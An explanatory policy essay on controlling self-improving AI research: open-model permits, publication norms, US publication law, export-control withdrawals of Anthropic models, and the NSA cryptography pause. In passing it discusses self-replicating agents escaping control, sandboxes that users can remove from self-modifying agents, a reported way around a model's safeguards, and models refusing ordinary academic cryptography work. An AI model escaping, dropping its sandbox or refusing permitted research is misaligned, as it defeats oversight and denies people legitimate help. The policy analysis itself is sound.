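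The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that governments should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits a society gives up, as when fear of nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, though he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. His objection has some merit against "absolute and complete" central control, which would burden a lot of harmless research. It is much weaker against lineage records and independent tests, which impose little burden and are useful even if AI never goes feral. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

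If some did escape, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He may be right, but even a contest that humanity survives could be expensive, and defenders would rather avoid it.

### Models that anyone can download

In practice, replication permits are hard to enforce on openly downloadable models, because anyone can copy one without asking. The person who downloads it can modify it on a private computer, leave the variant out of every register and delete the code that checks for a valid signature, so withdrawing the variant's approval has no effect.

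The PNAS paper argues that conditions already resemble an ecosystem, since "copying and modification are cheap" where developers publish their models' weights, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants succeed. But such copying also undermines the paper's demand for complete central control, because no central authority can control copies it doesn't know about.

Boudry replies that selection by many breeders differs from blind selection. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central programme, and their varied preferences made it less likely that every lineage would develop the same trait. In his view, if some people breed AI for fraud or cyberattacks, the harm comes from their intentions. This is a fair point about evolution, but it doesn't help a regulator, who would still have to identify those people to make them apply for a permit.

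Large models are somewhat easier to regulate than small ones because they need more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, so a cloud provider could ask for a permit. A model with eight billion parameters takes up only eight gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A permit system could therefore cover the largest open models reasonably well wherever cloud providers cooperated, but for small models it would depend on voluntary compliance.

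## Publication norms for self-improving AI

Publication norms are shared expectations about which results, code or models to publish, delay or withhold. Researchers rely on them whenever they finish a paper on an evolutionary search or a self-modifying agent, because in most cases no law decides for them. For example, a developer who worries about uncontrolled copies can decline to release the original.

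### Who decides what comes out

| Choice | What outsiders get | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Paper, code, prompts and logs | The authors, with their employer's consent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Publish results without methods | Evidence that something works | The company | Anthropic's account of the gains behind Mythos |
| Release in stages | Weaker versions first, then stronger ones | The developer | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
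| Give controlled access | Use of the system but not its code | The company that runs it | AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud |
| Delay | Everything, but later | The company's internal reviewers | Google DeepMind's reported embargo |
| Withhold | Nothing | The authors or their employer | MIRI's research after 2018 |

At a university, the authors usually decide for themselves. At a company they need permission from managers, who also have to think about competitors.

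Conferences and preprint servers have limited influence over what becomes public. A conference can reject a paper or ask its authors to discuss the risks, but by then most authors have already posted a preprint. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper by Zhang and colleagues had been public since May 2025 when ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for the 2026 meeting. A preprint server could act sooner, but its moderators mostly check that a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, and an author they turn away can post the paper on a personal website.

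A team that builds a self-modifying agent could release its work in stages, publishing the scores first, then the best evolved agent, and finally the loop that produced it. The evolved agent is a useful coding tool, while the loop lets other people continue evolving new agents. Pausing between stages only helps if someone studies what people do with the first release and can still cancel the next one.

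### Four attempts at restraint

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August while outside partners studied possible misuse. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

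Two recent computer science graduates had already released their own version of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release gave researchers about six months to study the smaller versions, but nobody knows whether it prevented harm or whether GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had gone further in November 2018 by making its new research non-disclosed by default. Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision to do so. MIRI feared that a better understanding of intelligence would also help people build dangerous systems. It also wanted its researchers to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later it announced that this line of research had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether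 the secrecy prevented any harm, because they never saw what MIRI withheld.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and charities, tried to spread the responsibility more widely. Its six recommendations asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, research leaders to look for those harms early in a project, and conferences and journals to consider them in peer review. The aim was to catch risky work before release without relying on individual authors to raise concerns. Conferences adopted the milder measures, such as checklists and ethics reviewers, but the separate review the Partnership wanted for high-risk papers never became standard.

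The fourth case had a different motive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, mainly to keep useful ideas from competitors, according to current and former staff. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic would wait six months, and researchers had to convince more people before release. About six weeks after the report, Google DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaEvolve.

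### AlphaEvolve, a recipe without the code

The AlphaEvolve paper contains much of what an engineer would need to build a similar system. Novikov and colleagues reduce the main loop to six lines of pseudocode, show an example prompt and the format for edits, and name the two models they used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made many quick proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which made fewer, better ones. They also report that thousands of model outputs are enough, whereas FunSearch, the laboratory's earlier system, used millions.

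Google did not release the program. It published the mathematical discoveries in a public notebook, where anyone can check them without repeating the search, for example by testing whether a proposed arrangement of circles fits in the square. But an outsider would need Google's workloads and machines to confirm how much the new scheduling rule saves in its data centres.

Google Cloud customers can now pay to use AlphaEvolve without getting its code. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the service sends modified programs to the customer, who tests them on any computer and returns the scores. Google therefore sees the programs and their scores but need not see the test, which best reveals the purpose of a search.

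Google withholds AlphaEvolve's code but lets other companies use the system. This protects the code but does little to limit who can speed up AI. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the throughput of one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines, after the system had tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Google probably would not have advertised this result if it had withheld the code to keep the ability scarce.

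### The Darwin Gödel Machine, released in full

Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, released the Darwin Gödel Machine's code openly. They also promised to release the full logs, prompts and evaluation tools. Their release plan excludes components that would give an agent elevated access to a computer, and it includes a sandbox that is on by default. The code comes with a warning that it runs untrusted programs written by a model.

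The researchers acknowledged that stronger coding agents could help people write harmful programs, but published because they judged that the benefits of studying self-improvement in a controlled and traceable way outweighed this risk. They advised against running the system without a sandbox or in security-sensitive settings. Most papers explain less, but anyone who downloads the system can ignore the advice and delete the sandbox.

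Later projects quickly built on the release, including *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues. This system chooses parent agents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Scientists share code to enable this kind of progress, which anyone who wants to slow self-improvement would hope to prevent.

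The code of the system that rewrites itself was open, while Google kept private the code of a system that improves scheduling rules and chip routines. If both teams had followed a norm based on danger, they would probably have done the reverse. Commercial incentives explain the difference better, because Google had a product to sell and the academic team mainly gained from having others use its work.

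### How soon outsiders rebuilt AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. Six days later, *OpenEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source implementation with the same main parts. Novikov and colleagues posted the AlphaEvolve paper on a preprint server on 16 June, almost four weeks after the open-source version appeared.

OpenEvolve's developer tested it on one of AlphaEvolve's published problems, which is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The first program reached about 1.87, and after 100 generations the search had reached 2.32. When progress stalled, the developer started a second phase with different settings and a prompt that suggested optimisation techniques. With this help, the search eventually reached 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

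By 19 June alfredclwong (2025), an engineer who builds such projects to practise research skills, had written another version. He criticised OpenEvolve's need for manual prompting and reported a better result on the circles. In September, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) presented *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from Sakana AI that beat AlphaEvolve's solution after about 150 attempts. They listed closed code among the problems they wanted to fix, and they took the edit format and the markers for protected code directly from the AlphaEvolve paper.

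CodeEvolve came out the next month, from a Brazilian financial company's research group and two universities. It was run with Google's models and with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download. With Qwen, it beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of the same work with leading closed models. No company could have stopped that search by refusing access to its model. CodeEvolve did substantially worse than AlphaEvolve on two problems about autocorrelation, a measure of how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself.

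The copies have since become ordinary research tools. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new results on an old combinatorics problem, found with a system based on OpenEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a large study that used AlphaEvolve itself, mentions another open-source system, DeepEvolve.

### What the withheld code was worth

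*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) suggests that the search code was not the most valuable part. It reports experiments on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. The better method asks a model for a batch of programs, runs them, shows the model a random selection of those that worked, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. This matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, and repeatedly asking the model with no feedback did so on two.

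Some of this is probably due to better models, since the experiment used Gemini 2.5, which is newer than the models in the AlphaEvolve paper. This makes withholding a method a less effective way to contain it, because with each new public model, a cruder copy is good enough.

The cheap methods did not match all of AlphaEvolve's results. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, and none of the $20 searches got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes another open system, argues that only a handful of industrial laboratories have the computing power to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results. This claim is too pessimistic about the small mathematical problems but plausible for the hardest ones and for searches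 that test each candidate on many chips.

Knowledge of the problem often mattered more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one inequality so that the programs could explore a larger class of functions. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new formulation, all three methods the researchers tried reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known score and several expert suggestions. ShinkaEvolve found its best solution in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one with a plain prompt.

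A published score helps people catch up even if they never see the code, because they learn that a better answer exists and roughly how good it is. The people who rebuilt AlphaEvolve had this help, so their results overstate how easily outsiders could have made the same discoveries first.

Copying GPT-2 took about six months and a large training run, while the first copy of AlphaEvolve took six days because its developer could rent the language models and only had to write the search loop. Withholding a trained model delays rivals because they have to pay for the training again, but withholding the code of an evolutionary search delays them very little once its developers have explained how it works. To keep others from building such systems, Google would have had to keep the method secret, and probably also the fact that it worked.

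If a search finds a better way to train models, the winning method and the scoring program would be the sensitive items. A laboratory could publish the general search loop and withhold both. Science would lose little, and most of what a competitor could use would be protected. AlphaEvolve's release partly followed this pattern, since Google described the loop fully but kept its internal test systems private.

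### The rules of conferences and companies

No major AI conference appears to have a rule specifically about research that speeds up AI research. Their rules deal with harm in general. NeurIPS required broader impact statements in 2020 and replaced them with a checklist in 2021. Its reviewers can also refer a paper for ethics review. ICML asks authors for an impact statement. ICLR has a code of ethics, and Zhang and colleagues declared that they had complied with it.

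Such questions suit papers on surveillance or fake videos, where the author can name a likely victim. A better coding agent hurts nobody directly, so an author could answer every question honestly without mentioning that the work might accelerate automated research.

Conference acceptances also indicate publication norms. ICLR accepted *ShinkaEvolve* for 2026, with its full code, as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Among other results, ShinkaEvolve produced a formula that spreads work evenly across the specialised parts of a language model during training. ICLR treated this research, in which AI improves the training of AI, like any other contribution. One of the field's leading conferences also planned a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

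Companies have come closer to a policy. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. This policy would cover most work on self-improvement, though Anthropic didn't single it out. Both companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for automated research, but these govern how a company handles a model, not whether its staff may publish a paper.

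Companies now publish little about how their models improve. When an outside study of their self-improvement work appeared in October 2026, Perrigo (2026) called it a "rare look" in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*. This secrecy is fairly recent. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. In 2022, Google published how performance depends on compute, data and model design.

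Fist and Khan of IFP want companies to return to something like that norm. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general trends, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They would make an exception for some new breakthroughs, particularly ones that foreign companies lack. They oppose a legal duty to disclose the science and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management. Instead, employees would have to press their managers to publish, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum would have to make publication an expectation. This division is reasonable, but each company would still decide for itself which results counted as breakthroughs.

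### One publisher is enough

Withholding a discovery works only if nearly every group that makes it does the same. Suppose 20 groups independently discover the same training trick, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it quiet. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. For that chance to fall below 10%, each group would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping quiet. This calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. Real groups would not, and a strong norm would make them behave more alike. But the norm would have to reach university laboratories, start-ups and hobbyists in many countries, including people who think secrecy is the greater danger.

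The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If many groups each estimate how dangerous a result is, some will underestimate the danger by chance. The group with the lowest estimate is the most likely to publish, so the group that most underestimates the danger decides for all of them, even if their average judgment was sound. The philosophers suggested that a group in this position should give weight to what the others have chosen, and hold back if most of them have. But it can only do that if it knows the others have the same result, which secrecy prevents.

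Competition, by contrast, encourages companies to keep methods secret, because they can go on using what they don't publish. The employees' letter of July 2026, quoted in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Declining to publish doesn't require a company to slow down, and it is the one form of caution that a profit-seeking company would often choose anyway.

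That makes the motive hard to determine. Anthropic's stated reason for not publishing capabilities research was to avoid accelerating the field. In November 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a statement describing Anthropic's "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same compute, as "a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate". It also included a prediction that Claude would eventually discover more of them by itself. Both reasons can be sincere, but an outsider who knows only that no paper was published can't tell which one decided the matter. The same doubt applies to the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

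The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a sharper version of this complaint in June. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), he argued that a laboratory that really wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, which he said advances the frontier and worsens the imbalance of power. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, and giving everyone the best model could help rivals catch up and then push ahead. But his argument provides a good test of motive, because a company that considers a method too dangerous for others to have should be able to say what limits it has placed on its own use.

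Companies that withhold results for safety could make that reason easier to believe without publishing the method. They could record the specific danger when they make the decision, set a date to reconsider it, and show the details to an outside reviewer with no stake in the company. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo has an end date, but its main purpose was to keep ideas from rivals. MIRI's policy is easier to believe because MIRI had no product to protect, but critics could not check its judgment either.

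## Government power to restrict research publication

A publication norm fails as soon as one group ignores it, but a government can fine or imprison people who disclose what it has forbidden. In the United States, however, no general law lets officials ban a scientific paper because it looks dangerous. They have to use laws written to keep state secrets and military inventions confidential, control exports and manage public spending, and a paper on self-improving AI can easily fall outside all of them.

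### What each law reaches

Classification applies mainly to the government's own information. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it and its disclosure could damage national security. The order exempts basic research with no clear connection to national security. People with access to the most sensitive secrets also agree to submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's royalties because he had not submitted his book for review, although the government did not claim that it revealed any secrets. This requirement does not cover a professor who evolves a better training method with private money and has signed no such agreement.

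Secrecy orders can bind private inventors, but only if they apply for a patent, so an inventor who publishes without filing avoids them. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, the agency can renew it, and violating it can lead to two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

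Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

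An agency can also attach conditions to a grant, such as advance notice of publication. These are easy to enforce because the agency can stop paying. They don't bind anyone who doesn't need a grant, and many private groups can afford a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which costs about $22,000.

### The exemption for fundamental research

The export rules exempt fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Most technology and software that is already public is also exempt. President Reagan applied a similar principle to federal grants in 1985, when he directed agencies to restrict fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute provided otherwise. A later president can replace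 that directive without congressional approval.

The export-control exemption applies only to published work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is public, so the export rules do not cover it. Google keeps AlphaEvolve's code private. If the Commerce Department decided to control that kind of software, it could require Google to get a licence before sharing the code with foreign staff. A laboratory that expects such a decision has a reason to publish its code beforehand.

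A university may also lose the fundamental research exemption if it voluntarily gives an agency a veto over a paper, because it has then accepted a restriction on publication. Asking the agency for comments that the authors are free to ignore carries less risk.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against AI models that were already on sale. Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, said the department had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. US citizens could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. It could not quickly check every customer's nationality, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that some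 of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign.

According to Anthropic's account in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that models already on the market carried the same risk. About two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports. Both models were available again on 1 July.

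Earlier in June, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the same pre-clearance system that the White House had disavowed. The Center for American Progress, which is on the other side of American politics from R Street, likewise describes the result as de facto licensing.

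The directive's legal basis was weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a deemed export requires a "release" of the controlled item. Each answer from a model is released to the user, but the directive named the models themselves, and Commerce's position is that potential access does not count as release. The department could have tried to put the models on its control list instead. Companies have trouble challenging such orders because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. The digital-rights group EFF calls the controls a further step in a campaign of unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying.

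The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could turn them off. Anthropic could not have recalled a published training method this way. If Commerce controlled an unpublished method as technology, a company would need licences before many of its foreign researchers could discuss their own work. This would greatly slow automated AI research inside American companies, but it would also encourage the foreign researchers to do the work in another country.

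### The NSA and the academics

In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, tried to control public-key cryptography, a mathematical method that lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Researchers at Stanford and MIT had developed it openly. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing such work might break the arms-export rules. This worried Stanford's lawyers. Because the university could defend Professor Martin Hellman more easily than his students, he presented their papers himself at a conference that October, and he was not prosecuted.

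In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by private inventors in Seattle. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government lifted the orders within months. That spring Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms-export rules against cryptographers' ideas would be unconstitutional.

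The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers. But it could not compel other researchers to participate, and the practice faded.

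A government request to withhold a paper can fail even when the researcher's employer complies. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

In the 1990s the government focused on products instead. Castro (2026) describes the Clipper Chip of 1993 in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. Government agencies would have held spare keys to this encryption device. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. Outside researchers could find the flaw because the voluntary system left them free to work and publish.

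### The pauses of autumn 2026

AI has given the NSA a new reason to worry about cryptography research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding results about the cryptography that protects the internet.

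The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the request was already weeks old. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites sources who say Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the talks to the summer. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and that officials feared China would steal the work.

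Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They promised more safeguards to stop customers or staff from using their models to attack widely used cryptography. They also said they would move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. They did not mention a pause.

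The Reuters sources say the NSA wants a pause and is also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them, and Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) also calls the agency's legal authority unclear. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA said on 8 December it was "not slowing down advances in technology". But DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

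None of the existing laws fits the request well. The companies paid for the research themselves, and publishing it would not require a patent. Export controls could cover the unpublished findings, but the Commerce Department administers those. The NSA therefore seems to have relied on cooperation. This was much easier for the NSA than it had been for Inman, because only three companies had to agree instead of a whole academic field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, even said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". After June, the companies also knew what the government might do if they refused.

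The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, since people need time to repair systems that depend on a broken cipher, but she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave them knowing less about which ciphers are safe. No one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, either. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that, and the two AI companies cited it in their own statement.

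Her last point matters most if rivals are close. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause may have used up almost two-thirds of the lead. Still, a short delay in publishing an attack clearly helps, because it gives users time to switch to safer encryption and can end once most of them have. No similar fix exists for a better way to train AI, so a government that suppressed one would have no clear point at which to release it.

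AI companies have also begun to restrict the use of their models for research. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now forbids customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, even if they belong to its programme for verified security researchers. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but admits that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory. Grubbs, a cryptographer, says models are already refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work. He fears that the NSA could gain the control over academic research that it failed to get in the 1970s.

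### Bombs and viruses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an example of a stronger law. It made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law was fairly easy to enforce because most weapons research took place in guarded government laboratories, whose staff had clearances and could lose their jobs. Spies still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. Someone who learned the design therefore still had most of the work to do, whereas someone who learns a better evolutionary search method can start using it the same day.

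In the life sciences, the US government has relied mainly on funding. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, but it had no power to order this. The journals waited, the board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers came out within months. The Dutch government did have legal power, and told Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one.

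A March 2012 US policy told federal agencies to review the projects they fund for certain dangerous experiments. A second policy, in force from September 2015, put a similar duty on institutions that receive federal funding. An early review is easier to enforce than a publication ban because the method may not exist yet and the laboratory wants its next grant. But the existing policy mostly missed research done without federal money, and a May 2025 executive order on dangerous virus research called for a strategy to cover it. Similar reviews of AI research would have this gap from the start because companies pay for most frontier work themselves.

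### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the US government to block a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. One influential opinion in that case would have allowed the government to block publication only if it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

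The government came closest to justifying a ban on publishing scientific information in 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it under the Atomic Energy Act, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, a newspaper printed a letter from someone else containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court ruled on whether the Act's born-secret provisions are constitutional.

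The Bernstein case is closer to AI research because it was about an algorithm. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without prompt review by a court. Its opinion is not binding, because the full appeals court withdrew it in order to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place.

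Other courts have agreed that code is speech but allowed some limits on what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. The government could make a similar argument for restricting a program that improves AI, but the argument would be weaker against a paper describing the program, since people read a paper for its ideas.

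The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as an expression of ideas. Peter Salib, another legal scholar, has argued that a model's outputs are not protected speech either. If they are right, the government can restrict a model much more freely than an account of how someone built it. That account would get the strongest protection, even though for an evolutionary search it may be what would help a rival most.

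The government cannot avoid these limits by making a company do the censoring. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Officials may still try to persuade them. A researcher who sued over Anthropic's new restrictions would have to show that the NSA had coerced the company into adopting them, which is difficult when both the company and the agency describe their relationship as cooperation.

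### An algorithm in a short paper

Suppose a research team working in the United States without government money finds an evolutionary algorithm that makes AI training much cheaper and fits in 20 lines. The government's options depend largely on whether the team wants to publish.

| Instrument | A university team that wants to publish | A company that keeps the algorithm secret |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Does not apply | Applies only if the company works for the government or under its control |
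| Secrecy order | Applies only if the team seeks a patent first | Applies only if the company seeks a patent |
| Export controls | Exempt as fundamental research | Could apply if Commerce controlled the technology |
| Funding conditions | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but it would have trouble defining what is secret. "Methods that make AI training cheaper" describes a large part of machine learning, a much broader subject than bomb design. Officials would also have to judge each method before anyone knew how well it worked. Since some methods help only large models, a reviewer might need a frontier company's compute to test them. NeurIPS, a single conference, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. At one working day per paper, reviewing them would take about 90 people a full year. A court would still want proof of serious harm from the particular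 paper the government tried to stop.

Short results also leak easily. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how someone worked out the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper in November. The paper was on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption. One of the many cryptographers briefed on it had posted a hash of the title, a code computed from the text, so that he could later prove he had known it. Another person used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A computer that tests a billion titles a second could try a trillion in about 17 minutes. An algorithm is harder to guess than a title, but a rival who learns that a cheap training method exists can use evolutionary search to look for it.

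The government would probably have more success restricting the models that researchers use than the papers they publish. It could ask the leading companies to make their models refuse to design or run searches for better training methods, as Anthropic's models now refuse to help break widely used ciphers. This would take effect before there was a paper to censor and would need the cooperation of only a few firms. But much of the blocked work would be ordinary machine learning, and the companies could exempt their own researchers. Outsiders could also use open models, as the CodeEvolve team did with Qwen, and no government can add refusals to copies that people have already downloaded.

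## What secrecy gains and what it costs science

A company that keeps a better research method secret gains time before its rivals find it. That time is valuable if the company is careful and uses it well. Either way, scientists outside the company can't check the result, build on it or warn about its flaws.

### Openness and the length of the lead

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out the main theory of this trade-off. He expects openness to do mostly good in the near term, because more people can use existing methods at little extra cost. He worries about the period just before AI surpasses people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and the leader's margin shrinks. If a safety measure takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system is finished, a leader who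 is less than six months ahead can't add it without letting a less careful developer overtake.

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one and finds a method that makes AI research 1.5 times as fast. If it publishes the method at once, both companies speed up equally, but the careless one would then need only two months to cover the three months of progress between them. If the careful company keeps the method secret for six months, it makes nine months of ordinary progress while its rival makes six. The gap grows to six months of progress, which would take the rival four months to cover even after it learned the method, so secrecy doubles the time the leader has to stop and fix something.

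Secrecy also helps a careless company keep its lead, which makes matters worse. A general rule of withholding research therefore favours whoever is ahead, whether or not they are careful.

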